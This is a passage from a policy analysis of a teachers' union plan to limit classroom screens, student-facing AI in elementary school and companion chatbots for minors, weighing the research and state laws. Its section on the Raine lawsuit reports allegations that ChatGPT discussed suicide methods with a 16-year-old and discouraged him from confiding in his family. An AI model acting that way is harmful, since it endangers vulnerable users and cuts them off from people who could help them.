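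Weingarten said in the speech that people learn more from hard copy than from digital text. This is right for older readers, but the difference is small. The best-known analysis, by Pablo Delgado and colleagues in 2018, pooled 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants and found an effect of −0.21 for reading on screens, according to the Technical University of Munich's page *Don't throw away your printed books*. The difference is somewhat smaller for tablets. *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper* (Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, 2023) found effects of about −0.11 when different people read in each medium and −0.10 when the same people read in both.

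Most of this research is on university students. When Delgado's group compared age groups, it had 36 results from undergraduates and only eight from grades one to six. The findings can't safely be extrapolated to five-year-olds, because studies disagree about whether the effect grows or shrinks with age. Salmerón and colleagues found in some of their analyses that screens hurt undergraduates' reading more than schoolchildren's. But they also describe an analysis of studies in Turkish in which the effect was −0.84 for fourth graders, about twice as large as for fifth graders. *Children's reading outcomes in digital and print mediums*, a systematic review, found that most studies show no difference between screens and print.

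Many five-year-olds can't yet read a text in either medium, so for them the question is how well they follow a story. Furenes, Kucirkova and Bus (2021), in *A Comparison of Children's Reading on Paper Versus Screen*, addressed this with 39 studies of 1,812 children aged one to eight, which makes theirs the most relevant analysis for point 1. The answer depended on the design of the book:

| Comparison | Result |
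|---|---|
| Digital copy of a paper book, nothing added | Children understood the paper book better |
| Digital book with extras that support the story | Children did better with the digital book |
| Digital book with a built-in dictionary | Children learned more words, but understood the story no better or worse |
| Paper book with an adult, against an enhanced digital book alone | The adult with the paper book was more effective |

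Some extras support the story, such as pictures that move in time with the narration. Unrelated extras, such as games, can distract children from it. The last row of the table is the best evidence for Weingarten's position, but it mostly supports having an adult with the child. A district that replaced tablets with paper books but left each child to read alone would lose the benefit.

Her claim about notes is almost no use here. Horvath's *Written Testimony* to the Senate Commerce Committee lists an effect of −0.21 for typed notes against handwritten ones, from four meta-analyses covering 238 studies, and −0.58 in classes longer than 30 minutes, from just five studies. It does not give the participants' ages. First graders do not take notes on lectures, and many are still learning to form their letters. There may well be a good case for teaching them to form letters with a pencil, but it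 would have to come from research on learning to write.

### Software that has helped young children

The evidence against a general ban is also modest. In *Can the computer replace the adult for storybook reading?*, Takacs, Swart and Bus (2014) compared print stories for young children with multimedia stories, which add features such as animation and sound. Multimedia stories had an advantage of 0.19 overall and 0.23 for story comprehension. Furenes and colleagues explain that the comprehension benefit appeared when children had the print book without an adult's guidance, and that there was no difference when an adult guided them through it.

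This matters in an ordinary classroom, where one teacher may have 24 children. While she teaches reading to six of them, the other 18 have no adult to read to them. Their realistic alternatives to a good digital story are a paper book on their own, a worksheet or play. Play may be the best of these for other reasons, but in the experiments on story comprehension, children did better with the screen than with a paper book and no adult.

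The evidence in Horvath's testimony is more favorable to educational technology than it first appears. His table gives an effect of −0.03 for the primary years, from 27 meta-analyses covering 781 studies, and −0.30 for one-to-one laptops. But he subtracted 0.42 from every published result in the table, which he gives as the average effect of ordinary classroom instruction. Without the subtraction, the effects are +0.39 and +0.12. The adjustment would make sense if the studies had compared software with no teaching. Where the comparison group had ordinary lessons, the published result already excluded the effect of those lessons, and Horvath subtracted it a second time.

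The +0.39 is probably too high as well. It combines good and bad studies of many kinds of software, and the primary years extend past second grade. In *Hot takes blaming edtech lack nuance*, Horn (2026) criticizes Horvath for averaging over "vastly different programs", a fair objection to the +0.39 too. A 2024 meta-analysis led by Rebecca Silverman of Stanford covered 119 studies of technology for early literacy, and an article quoted in the newsletter HxLibraries reports that the programs produced at best marginal gains on standardized tests. Most had little or no effect, or a harmful one.

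Trials of the devices themselves are not much more encouraging. Bando, Gallego and colleagues (2017), in *Books or laptops?*, ran a randomized trial that replaced textbooks with laptops in elementary schools in poor Honduran communities. After a year, they detected no difference in mathematics. Genota (2018), in *Research Report*, writes that mathematics scores in Mooresville, North Carolina, rose significantly after the district introduced a laptop program in 2009, while reading results were mixed. Genota does not report separate results for the early grades.

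A school board could reasonably conclude from this research that most software for six-year-olds isn't worth buying. It would have much less reason to think that 20 minutes a day with a well-chosen program does harm.

The evidence that devices help is strongest for the children covered by the exception in point 1. For pupils with learning disorders, Horvath's table implies an effect of +0.47 before his subtraction. Furenes and colleagues describe a study in which five- to seven-year-olds at risk of learning disabilities learned more vocabulary from using a digital book on their own than from having an adult read them a print book. Many such children have no formal diagnosis at that age, so a school that required one before allowing a device would exclude some of the pupils most likely to benefit.

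### The precedent of phone bans

Weingarten presented phone restrictions as a success to build on. She said teachers in states with restrictions report more engaged pupils, and hallways and lunchrooms full of "chatter and laughter".

The Scorecard's researchers describe the early effects of smartphone bans on achievement as positive but small, and they also cite evidence that disciplinary actions increased, especially among minority students. But Jacobs quotes Andreas Schleicher, who runs the OECD's international tests, as saying that a smartphone ban is "the only thing that works".

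Phone bans are a poor guide to removing tablets from first grade. Pupils' own phones mostly compete with the lesson, so a school gives up little by banning them, whereas teachers use tablets chosen by the school for the lesson itself and would have to replace them with something else. There is also little to learn about young children from phone bans, because elementary schools had fewer phones to remove and stricter rules to begin with. In December 2024, NCES found that 86 percent of elementary schools already prohibited phones in class, compared with 55 percent of high schools.

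Point 1 has one practical advantage over a phone ban. The school could stop handing out the devices, so teachers would not have to confiscate anything, and the increase in discipline would probably not recur.

The parallel with phones is closer in high school. In a Fordham Institute survey that Jacobs describes, three-quarters of high school students said they used school devices or phones in class every day for things like social media, games, videos, messages or shopping. The plan would let high school students keep their laptops.

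### A first-grade reading test without the screen

A first-grade class of 24 might take an online reading test in September, January and May. Each child would put on headphones and answer questions for about 45 minutes, with the program picking harder or easier questions as it goes. The teacher would watch the room and have the scores the same day.

Under point 1, she would probably test the children one at a time. Each child would read a list of words and a short passage aloud from paper, then answer a few questions about the passage. The figures below assume ten minutes per child, including the time to fetch the next one.

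| Over a school year | Online test | One-to-one test on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time for each child | 2 hours 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Testing time for the teacher | 2 hours 15 minutes | 12 hours |

The children would spend less time on tests, but the teacher would spend nearly ten hours more. During the 12 hours of testing, someone else would need to teach the other 23 children. A school with four first-grade classes would need 48 hours of testing a year, or eight six-hour days, and could assign that work to a reading specialist or a trained aide. The ten points don't specifically provide for this, though the union could fairly reply that its general demand for more school funding covers it.

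The teacher would notice problems that a score can't show, such as a boy who guesses "house" for "horse" from the first letters, or a girl who reads every word correctly but can't retell the story. The district would lose automatic scoring and some consistency, because two teachers may disagree about whether a hesitation is an error. It would also have a harder time comparing its schools, unless it bought a standardized paper test and trained people to give it.

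Paper tests might also be more accurate. In *Digital Tests Don't Require Digital Classrooms*, a post republished by the National Education Policy Center, Horvath describes a study of two similar groups of fifth graders who learned the same material. Over a semester, scores rose about 14 percent in the group tested on paper and fell about 5 percent in the group tested on screen. A six-year-old who struggles with a mouse could do even worse, though the study did not include children that young. Horvath wants tests that affect a child's future options to return to paper, including MAP, a computer test that many elementary schools give several times a year.

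Banning the tests does little to reduce screen time, though. Horvath estimates that children need only one to three practice sessions of 10 to 20 minutes before a digital test. Even with an hour of practice, the three online tests would take a first grader a little over three hours a year, compared with at least 45 hours for the penguin game.

The ban on tests might matter more for what schools buy. Education Next's *Logged In, Tuned Out* lists preparation for computerized state tests among the reasons schools gave for screen time in class, and a school that owns a tablet for every first grader is likely to find other uses for it. But a school could instead give the tests on laptops borrowed from its fifth-grade classrooms three times a year. Federal law requires state reading and mathematics tests from third grade on, and many states give them online. Pupils would therefore need to learn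 the format soon after the ban ended, though an hour in third grade would be enough if Horvath is right about practice.

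## No student-facing AI in elementary school

The plan would let pupils have laptops at school from third grade, but they could not use AI on them until middle school. Dozens of experiments have studied students who learn with AI, but nearly all the participants were teenagers or adults, so the case for the ban depends mostly on beliefs about how young children develop and on how far results from 15-year-olds apply to 9-year-olds.

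### Which products would go

A ban on student-facing AI would clearly cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Khanmigo, which coaches a pupil through a problem without giving the answer. It would probably also cover AI reading tutors such as Amira, which listens to a child read aloud and corrects mistakes immediately. Other cases are less clear, because schools have used some kinds of AI for years without calling them AI.

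| Product | What it does for a fourth grader | Would point 2 remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Explains or writes whatever the child asks for | Yes |
| Khanmigo | Gives hints and asks questions about a math problem | Yes |
| AI reading tutor | Listens to the child read and corrects errors | Probably |
| Adaptive practice without generative AI | Chooses the next problem and shows prewritten hints | Unclear |
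| Dictation | Turns the child's speech into text | Unclear |
| Translation | Puts a worksheet into the child's first language | Unclear |
| Search engine with AI answers | Shows a written answer above the links | Unclear |

A rule limited to generative AI would allow adaptive practice, which draws on problems that people wrote in advance. But read strictly, it would ban translation programs, because they produce new text, and allow a reading tutor that recognizes speech and replies only with recorded prompts. The union presumably wants to allow the translation programs and ban the tutor.

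The union's worry about cognitive offloading suggests a different test, based on whether the tool does the work the child is supposed to be learning to do. That test would rule out dictation software in a spelling lesson but allow it for a science report. It would usually allow Khanmigo too, since Khanmigo withholds answers, but point 2 would still remove it. The union must therefore object to something besides offloading, probably the time children spend with a machine instead of a teacher.

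Until someone settles the definition, districts will have to judge each product separately, as New York City has with its list of disabled tools. A careless definition could do the most damage in adaptive practice. In *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, the economist Philip Oreopoulos reported on a practice program that predates AI tutors. Test scores rose among elementary pupils but not among middle school pupils, apparently because the older pupils had less time to practice. A broad ban could take such software away from the age group whose scores rose, while middle schools kept it.

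### The argument for waiting

Point 2 gives two purposes for the ban: preventing harm and building skills "like relationship-building and persistence". Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Children learn to persist, and to get along with others, by doing difficult things themselves and with other people.
2. AI makes it easy to skip the effort.
3. Damage at this age is hard to undo.
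4. Schools should therefore keep AI away from elementary pupils.

Good evidence from outside AI research supports the claim about how children develop these skills. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, write that researchers have firmly established which experiences build self-regulation, motivation and social skills. The claim that 20 minutes a day with an AI tutor crowds out those experiences needs separate evidence. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the experiments on AI in education for Stanford in November 2026, found little evidence on how routine use of AI for learning affects students socially or emotionally.

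Researchers have tested offloading more than any other part of the argument, though mostly on older students. They have not tested whether the harm lasts, because nobody has followed young AI users over several years. Weingarten told the Press Club that "experiments can go wrong", which is true but doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. She also cited the cognitive scientist Dan Willingham, who thinks students are probably less willing to pay attention, not less able to, and she called this "a problem we can deal with". If so, at least one of the harms she fears from technology is reversible.

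An irreversible harm would justify waiting even if it were fairly unlikely, as long as students lost little by waiting. How much they would lose depends on how much AI tutors help. The AFT also sets no end date for the wait. It asks for research on AI in point 8, but in point 2 it doesn't describe a finding that would lift the ban.

### Three trials from 2026

The most favorable result comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classrooms. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms within each school and grade to use Gemini's tutoring mode in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks. The other classrooms kept their usual lessons.

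Pupils in the Gemini group scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and give the tests.

In those lessons, teachers set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterward. Pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations. Point 2 would allow something close to this for 13-year-olds in the United States, under an educator's supervision, so the results support the plan's rule for older pupils more than they count against its ban for younger ones. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI tutor may add more there than it would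 in an American school.

An American trial had weaker results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on two school years of using Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khanmigo with Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Pupils in those grades who were behind in mathematics used both in their daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Similar pupils in the other grades had the usual mix of teacher-led practice and software without an AI tutor.

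Being assigned to the program raised pupils' scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. The implied gain for a pupil who took part for all of the second year was 0.14. But earlier studies found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI, and Oreopoulos and Low write that the AI tutor isn't needed to explain the scores. They can't rule out that it helped a little, because they didn't directly compare Khan Academy with and without Khanmigo.

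The chat records show that pupils seldom asked Khanmigo for help, which may explain why it made so little difference. In the second year, 96 percent of pupils messaged it at least once, but the median pupil sent nothing on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

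A shorter experiment in the same district isolated the effect of an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and other colleagues had 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 practice mathematics on a computer, and randomly gave some of them an AI tutor for hints and explanations. Pupils with the tutor were more accurate on the next question, but they worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. Walker and colleagues report no significant overall improvement on a later test.

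These trials don't support a single estimate of how much AI tutoring helps. Pupils gained most where a teacher built the lesson around the tool, and little where the pupils themselves had to decide to ask for help. An eight-year-old is probably even less likely than a 13-year-old to know what to ask.

### Khan Academy's disappointment

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, predicted a revolution in learning when he introduced the AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023. Three years later he said that for many students it had been "a non-event" and they "just didn't use it much", according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which only a few do.

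Khan later wrote in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he was not abandoning the work. He was also more upbeat about the Tennessee trial than its researchers were. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he chose the gain of 0.14 as the number to "anchor on". That is a fair number for the whole program with pupils who stay in it, but it is weak evidence of Khanmigo's own effect, because most of the program was ordinary practice.

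Khan Academy has since changed the product. In January 2026 it made the chat window open by itself instead of waiting for a click. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* describes a larger redesign for districts that summer, which includes giving Khanmigo a record of the skills a pupil has mastered so that it can offer to review earlier ones. In six months of product tests that ended in April, Khan Academy found a six-percentage-point improvement by its own measure. The larger redesign came too late for the Tennessee trial, so the version pupils now use may do better.

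A tutor that starts talking as soon as a child hesitates may worry the union more than one that most pupils ignore, because it could cut short the struggle Weingarten wants to protect. An ignored tutor can't have had much effect on either pupils' learning or their persistence. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way." More prompting from the tutor may solve that problem, or it may just produce more one-word answers.

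### Practice with AI, then a test without it

Researchers measure offloading by letting students study or practice with AI, then testing them without it. If students relied on the AI instead of thinking for themselves, they do well in practice but poorly on the test.

Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye over four 90-minute math sessions. Some students had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and others had a tutoring version that used guidance from teachers and withheld answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot got better grades on practice problems but did 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss, according to a review by Walker and colleagues that also covers the other experiments below.

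| Students | What they did with AI | How they did without it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high school students, Türkiye | Practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot | 17 percent worse on an exam |
| 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, England | Studied two texts with a chatbot instead of taking notes | Understood and remembered less |
| 85 business undergraduates, Brazil | Prepared a presentation with ChatGPT | Lower scores on a surprise test 45 days later |
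| 211 undergraduates, United States | Learned a technical topic and wrote an essay with AI | Higher knowledge scores at once and a week later |
| 58 high school students, United States | Learned neuroscience from an AI-adapted textbook with quizzes | Higher scores at once and three to seven days later |

AI can leave students worse prepared, but it doesn't always. Walker and colleagues suggest the most plausible explanation, which is that students learn more when they use AI to explain material than when they use it to produce their work. In the American essay experiment, gains lasted better among students who mainly asked AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays. The students chose how to use it, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

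Withholding answers is not a reliable solution either. In another experiment, 199 American college students got feedback on practice tasks from an AI program. Those who immediately saw the answer and an explanation did better on the later test than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. Khanmigo and similar tutors use the slower method, partly to prevent offloading.

The English pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it helped them more, although they learned least from it. A school therefore can't judge a tool by asking pupils whether they like it, and younger children are unlikely to be better judges of their own learning.

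It is hard to say whether offloading would be worse for a nine-year-old than for a teenager. A fourth grader has less self-control and knows less, so she is less able to catch a chatbot's mistakes. If it does her long division, she gets no practice. But fourth graders also do more of their work in front of a teacher, and many type too slowly to paste a whole assignment into a chatbot. The closest data come from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, and cover 3.2 million interactions by students from fifth grade through college. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on problems they could easily copy into a chatbot when they were unsupervised. On supervised questions, the odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to problems that were harder to copy. The drop in time was among the older students, which fits the idea that young children had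 not yet started using chatbots this way.

A ban on pupils' use of AI also wouldn't cover their teachers' use of it, which can affect pupils too and which the plan would permit in every grade. In a trial in Türkiye with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12, some teachers received a chatbot to help them plan and prepare materials. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told the students about the chatbot. Average exam scores did not change. The teachers had mostly accepted what the chatbot wrote with little revision.

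### Reading tutors

The ban is hardest to justify for AI reading tutors. The child reads the story aloud while the program listens, so there is little risk of her offloading the work to the AI. Without the program, she often wouldn't read aloud at all, because a teacher rarely has time to hear every pupil read individually each week.

The union's concern about relationships still applies, because the child is reading to a machine rather than a person. LA School Report quotes an official in one district who is trying to limit screen time and tells teachers that any intervention for a struggling pupil "has to come from a human teacher."

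In a reply to Jared Cooney Horvath, Weingarten's main authority on screens, Amira Learning argues that its product, Amira, works with relatively little screen time. It cites an outside evaluation of nearly 80,000 pupils in Louisiana, a matched comparison of more than 15,000 in Texas, and evaluations by university centers in Utah and at Columbia. The Louisiana and Texas studies meet the second-highest of four standards of evidence in federal education law, a standard that does not require random assignment. The company also claims that Amira fits Horvath's exception for software that trains one defined skill, adapts to the pupil and corrects errors immediately. If the company reads him correctly, the union's ban is stricter than what Horvath advises.

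Studies without random assignment can mislead because the pupils who use a program most may already be doing well. The heaviest users were already doing well in two trials of an unnamed reading tutor. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) followed 355 elementary pupils in two districts, one with grades 1 to 5 in after-school programs and the other with grades 1 to 3 during school. More than 80 percent came from low-income families. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to use the tutor alone or in a small group with a human helper, who encouraged them but did not teach reading.

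The schools expected every pupil to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among those working alone, nearly half never used the tutor. Average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, far below the 30 minutes the provider says pupils need before they benefit. Those who used it tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education.

Human helpers added one minute a week in the after-school district and about four in the other, where the helpers were middle school pupils. They did not improve reading scores. In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, a Brookings commentary hopeful about such tools, Burns (2026) recommends combining AI with human tutors. These trials suggest that the human needs to do more than keep the children company.

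Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trials can't show whether it teaches reading better than a book or a worksheet. They do show that schools can set aside an hour a week for an AI tutor and children may still hardly use it. That low use is also some evidence against the fear that young children will rely on AI too much.

An independent randomized trial may provide a better test. Boston University (2026) chose Amira for it from 32 applicants in March. If pupils who use Amira end up reading better than similar pupils who don't, the union will find it much harder to defend a ban with no exception for reading tutors.

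### How little concerns children under 11

By June 2026, Walker and colleagues had found 42 rigorous studies of AI that students use themselves. None of the samples they list consists only of elementary pupils, and they describe only the ALEKS study as including fifth grade. Several samples are close to elementary age. Two studies of Coursemojo, a reading and writing program, compared about 4,800 sixth graders (usually aged 11 or 12) in 25 American schools. Those who used it had higher state test scores, but students were not randomly assigned to use it.

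One trial outside that list did include elementary-age children. Oreopoulos and Low describe an evaluation of Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp, in 11 Ghanaian schools. Pupils had two sessions a week and gained about 0.36 standard deviations, but that figure is an average over all pupils, who ranged from third to ninth grade.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a much rosier picture, but some contain serious errors. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported that all 39 meta-analyses had found substantial benefits from AI in education. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Many of the studies pooled in these meta-analyses did not measure what AI added. In one study, nursing students who studied for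 three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. A Nature journal has retracted one of the meta-analyses.

In the *Education Week* article *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, Sawchuk (2026) also reported that these syntheses are deeply flawed. A separate analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, covered 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias, which arises when journals publish favorable results and the rest go unpublished. The researchers still find it plausible that AI helps people learn, according to a post on the National Education Policy Center's site, but they do not think the evidence supports any recommendation to schools.

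This removes what would have been the strongest evidence against the ban. It doesn't show that AI harms anyone, so it helps the union less than it hurts the union's opponents. The remaining evidence on how AI affects nine-year-olds comes from the reading-tutor trials, part of the Ghanaian trial, and studies that companies cite for their own products.

The ban could also keep that evidence scarce. Point 2 has no exception for research, so a district that followed it strictly could not take part in a trial of Amira with second graders, or of a redesigned Khanmigo with fifth graders. The union asks for this kind of research in point 8, and could resolve the conflict by allowing independent trials with parents' consent.

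### Would a ban widen the gap between rich and poor?

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology in schools, has objected to the ban because of unequal access. For example, a child whose parents pay for an AI tutor and sit with her while she uses it would keep that help, while a child who could get it only at school would lose it.

The trials make unequal access to AI less alarming, because access alone did so little. Most of the pupils in the reading-tutor trials were poor. They had free access and time set aside to use the tutor, yet nearly half of those working alone never logged in. In Sierra Leone, pupils did use AI heavily, and the strongest gained most. Each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score added about 0.2 to the benefit. Giving every child the same tutor could therefore widen the gap between strong and weak pupils, even if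 it narrowed the gap in access.

Cost is a better argument for Brizard's side, because a poor district can afford the Tennessee program but not human tutoring. According to Oreopoulos and Low, human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average but often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year. The Tennessee program produced roughly a quarter of that gain for about $15.

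But most of that cheap gain seems to have come from practice on Khan Academy, and the district could keep the exercises while turning Khanmigo off. Poor pupils would then lose very little under the ban. If the union's definition of AI also covered ordinary practice software, Brizard's objection would be much stronger.

### Would children start too late?

Another objection is that children who will work with AI all their lives should begin early. Under the plan, they would begin in about sixth grade, with seven years of school left. The particular skills they would miss also don't seem to last long. For example, a pupil who learned in 2024 to click on Khanmigo's chat icon would no longer have needed to do so by early 2026, because the window opened by itself.

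Some of the skill of using AI is more durable. In an experiment with 179 American undergraduates, those who were better at prompting an AI program and checking its output learned more from it. Checking depends heavily on knowing the subject, and a child who can't yet estimate 38 times 52 won't notice when a chatbot gets it wrong. That favors spending the elementary years on arithmetic and reading, as the union wants.

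Schools could also teach young children about AI without having them use it. A third-grade class could compare a chatbot's printed paragraph about frogs with a library book and mark the errors. Point 2 appears to allow this. The union has not said whether AI is "student-facing" when only the teacher uses it, so it is less clear whether a teacher could type the children's questions into a chatbot on the classroom screen.

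### Pupils with disabilities and English learners

The objection about disabled pupils is the easiest to answer, because the union could copy the special-needs exception from point 1 into point 2.

That wording would not clearly cover English learners. A girl who has just arrived from Haiti might use a translation app to follow a science lesson and answer a question. Her teacher could translate the worksheet in advance and print it, because that is the teacher's own use of AI. The girl could then read the question in Haitian Creole, but she could not answer it unless someone in the room spoke the language. Federal civil rights law requires schools to help such pupils take part in lessons, but largely lets schools choose how.

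None of the 42 studies in the Stanford review sampled only pupils with disabilities or only English learners in American schools. This gap matters less for dictation and translation than for tutors, because dictation and translation are mainly meant to let a child take part in the lesson at all. They still carry a risk of offloading, since a pupil who translates everything may learn English more slowly, and one who always dictates may never learn to spell. Teachers already make this kind of judgment when they decide how long a child needs extra help, and a ban without exceptions would stop them from making it about these tools.

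### AI at home

A school rule against AI doesn't cover what students do after school. Weingarten said in her speech that more than half of 11-year-olds have a smartphone. Any of them can ask a chatbot to do their homework. If the danger is that students offload their thinking to AI, much of that danger comes from use outside school, without a teacher's supervision.

The ban still has some value because the school controls about six hours of a child's day and can keep AI out of them, just as it provides physical education for children who watch television all evening. But the rule would do more good if teachers also changed the homework they assign. They could have pupils write and solve problems in class, where teachers can see the effort, and assign reading or a conversation with a grandparent for the evening. The union's preference for portfolios and projects would make this harder in the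 upper elementary grades, because a child can take a half-finished project home and complete it with a chatbot's help.

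## No companion chatbots before age 16

The rest of point 2 is mostly about school, but the ban on companion chatbots would also apply at home. Jones and Beam point out that young people often use companions outside school hours. New York City schools ban companions in every grade, and the union's contracts with AI companies prohibit them too, but a child can still open a private account. Stopping that would take a law that binds the companies, and they would need a way to tell who is under 16.

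### What counts as a companion

An app that sells a virtual girlfriend clearly fits the union's description of a program that simulates a human relationship. Torney (2025), testifying to the Senate for Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, defined AI companions by their primary purpose of meeting social needs such as companionship, romance or mental health support.

The union has not said whether its ban would depend on a product's purpose or on what a chatbot can do. A ban based on purpose would not stop a lonely 14-year-old from telling ChatGPT about her day and getting a kind answer, because people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. A ban based on what a chatbot can do would cover nearly every general chatbot, including the one the plan lets her use in history class with a teacher supervising.

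State lawmakers have leaned toward the second approach. California's definition covers a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general chatbots. New York's newest definition, in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is broader and covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

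An essay in The Fulcrum proposes getting around the problem by making chatbots less like people by default when children use them. A child could still get help with homework, with less risk of becoming attached to the chatbot. Someone would still have to decide which features make a chatbot too human, but that seems easier than sorting every product into companions and non-companions.

### The Raine lawsuit

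Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Four of the seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* concern defective design or a failure to warn, similar to claims in a suit over a dangerous car.

The parents allege that he turned to ChatGPT for homework help in September 2024. The conversations became friendlier and he began to open up about his life, according to the complaint as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The complaint alleges that by January the chatbot was discussing suicide methods with him, and that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times in all. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, an advocacy group's summary, says this was six times as often as he did, and that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his family what he was thinking.

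OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In court, the company said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' facts could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still keep the conversation going. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict, so the parents' account of ChatGPT's role in their son's death remains an allegation.

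More suits followed on October 14, 2026, when eight state attorneys general filed coordinated complaints against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August.

The AFT's ban might not have covered Adam Raine. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion, and he was 16 when he died. Only one of the union's two wordings of the age limit, "through age 16", would clearly include a 16-year-old. The plan's other rule, that educators must supervise older pupils' use of AI, is more relevant to his case, since he allegedly began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork. But it would help only if it applied to homework, which the union has left open. The age limit would have covered a Colorado girl in McQue's story, who was 13 when she started using AI chatbots and died by suicide within a year.

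### How many teenagers use companions, and what it does to them

The most commonly cited figure comes from Common Sense Media's 2025 polling, which found that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and more than half used them regularly, according to Find Way's *Parents of deceased teen Adam Raine urge Senate to act* (2025), a blog's repost of a news story. Numbers that high probably depend on what teenagers count as a companion. One who asks ChatGPT for advice after a breakup could reasonably answer either way. The 72 percent also includes those who tried a companion once out of curiosity, and it doesn't separate teenagers under 16, whom the ban would affect, from older ones.

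Research on harm from companion chatbots is limited compared with the alarm about it. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist, warned the Senate about chatbots' risks to teenagers and about chatbots inside toys for infants and toddlers. Read literally, the AFT's ban would cover these toys if they act as friends. He disclosed in a footnote that several of the papers he relied on were preprints or preliminary data still under review.

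Jonathan Haidt's conversation with Weingarten helped inspire the plan. His newsletter, After Babel, cites a survey of adults who use Replika, a companion app. Most reported no loss of in-person relationships, but 8 percent said the app displaced them, as did 13 percent of users in crisis. The newsletter treats this as a warning for teenagers, who have less experience to draw on. That is plausible, but the survey included no minors, and people are not especially good judges of what an app has displaced.

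Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) separates the harms into three layers, which are missing guardrails, addictive design and disruption of children's social skills. Most legislation deals only with the first. Training a chatbot to stop discussing self-harm would fix a missing guardrail, but it wouldn't help a 13-year-old who practices friendship mainly on a program that never gets bored or offended. This third harm is closest to the union's own reasoning, because the union writes in point 2 about building children's skill at relationships. It is also the hardest to measure, since researchers would have to follow children for years.

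The evidence that companion chatbots benefit minors is not obviously better. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that companions can serve young people as therapists, tutors or coaches. These uses are quite different, so a trial of an AI tutor is weak evidence of whether a chatbot can safely stand in for a therapist.

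### The law in late 2026

Twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Ten also require safeguards for minors, such as blocking sexual content. California and New York, both among the twelve, passed stricter laws that autumn.

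| Measure | Status | What a 15-year-old could have |
|---|---|---|
| The AFT's demand | Union policy | No companion |
| GUARD Act, in Congress | Passed a Senate committee | No companion, until 18 |
| New York's October law | Takes effect January 2027, by the bill's text | A chatbot without the banned features, until 18 |
| Connecticut | Takes effect in 2027 | A companion only if certain harmful interactions are not foreseeable |
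| California's Adam's Law | Most duties begin July 2027 | A companion with safeguards and parental controls |
| Colorado, Georgia | Take effect in 2027 | A companion with safeguards; companies must estimate ages, in Georgia only for some risks |
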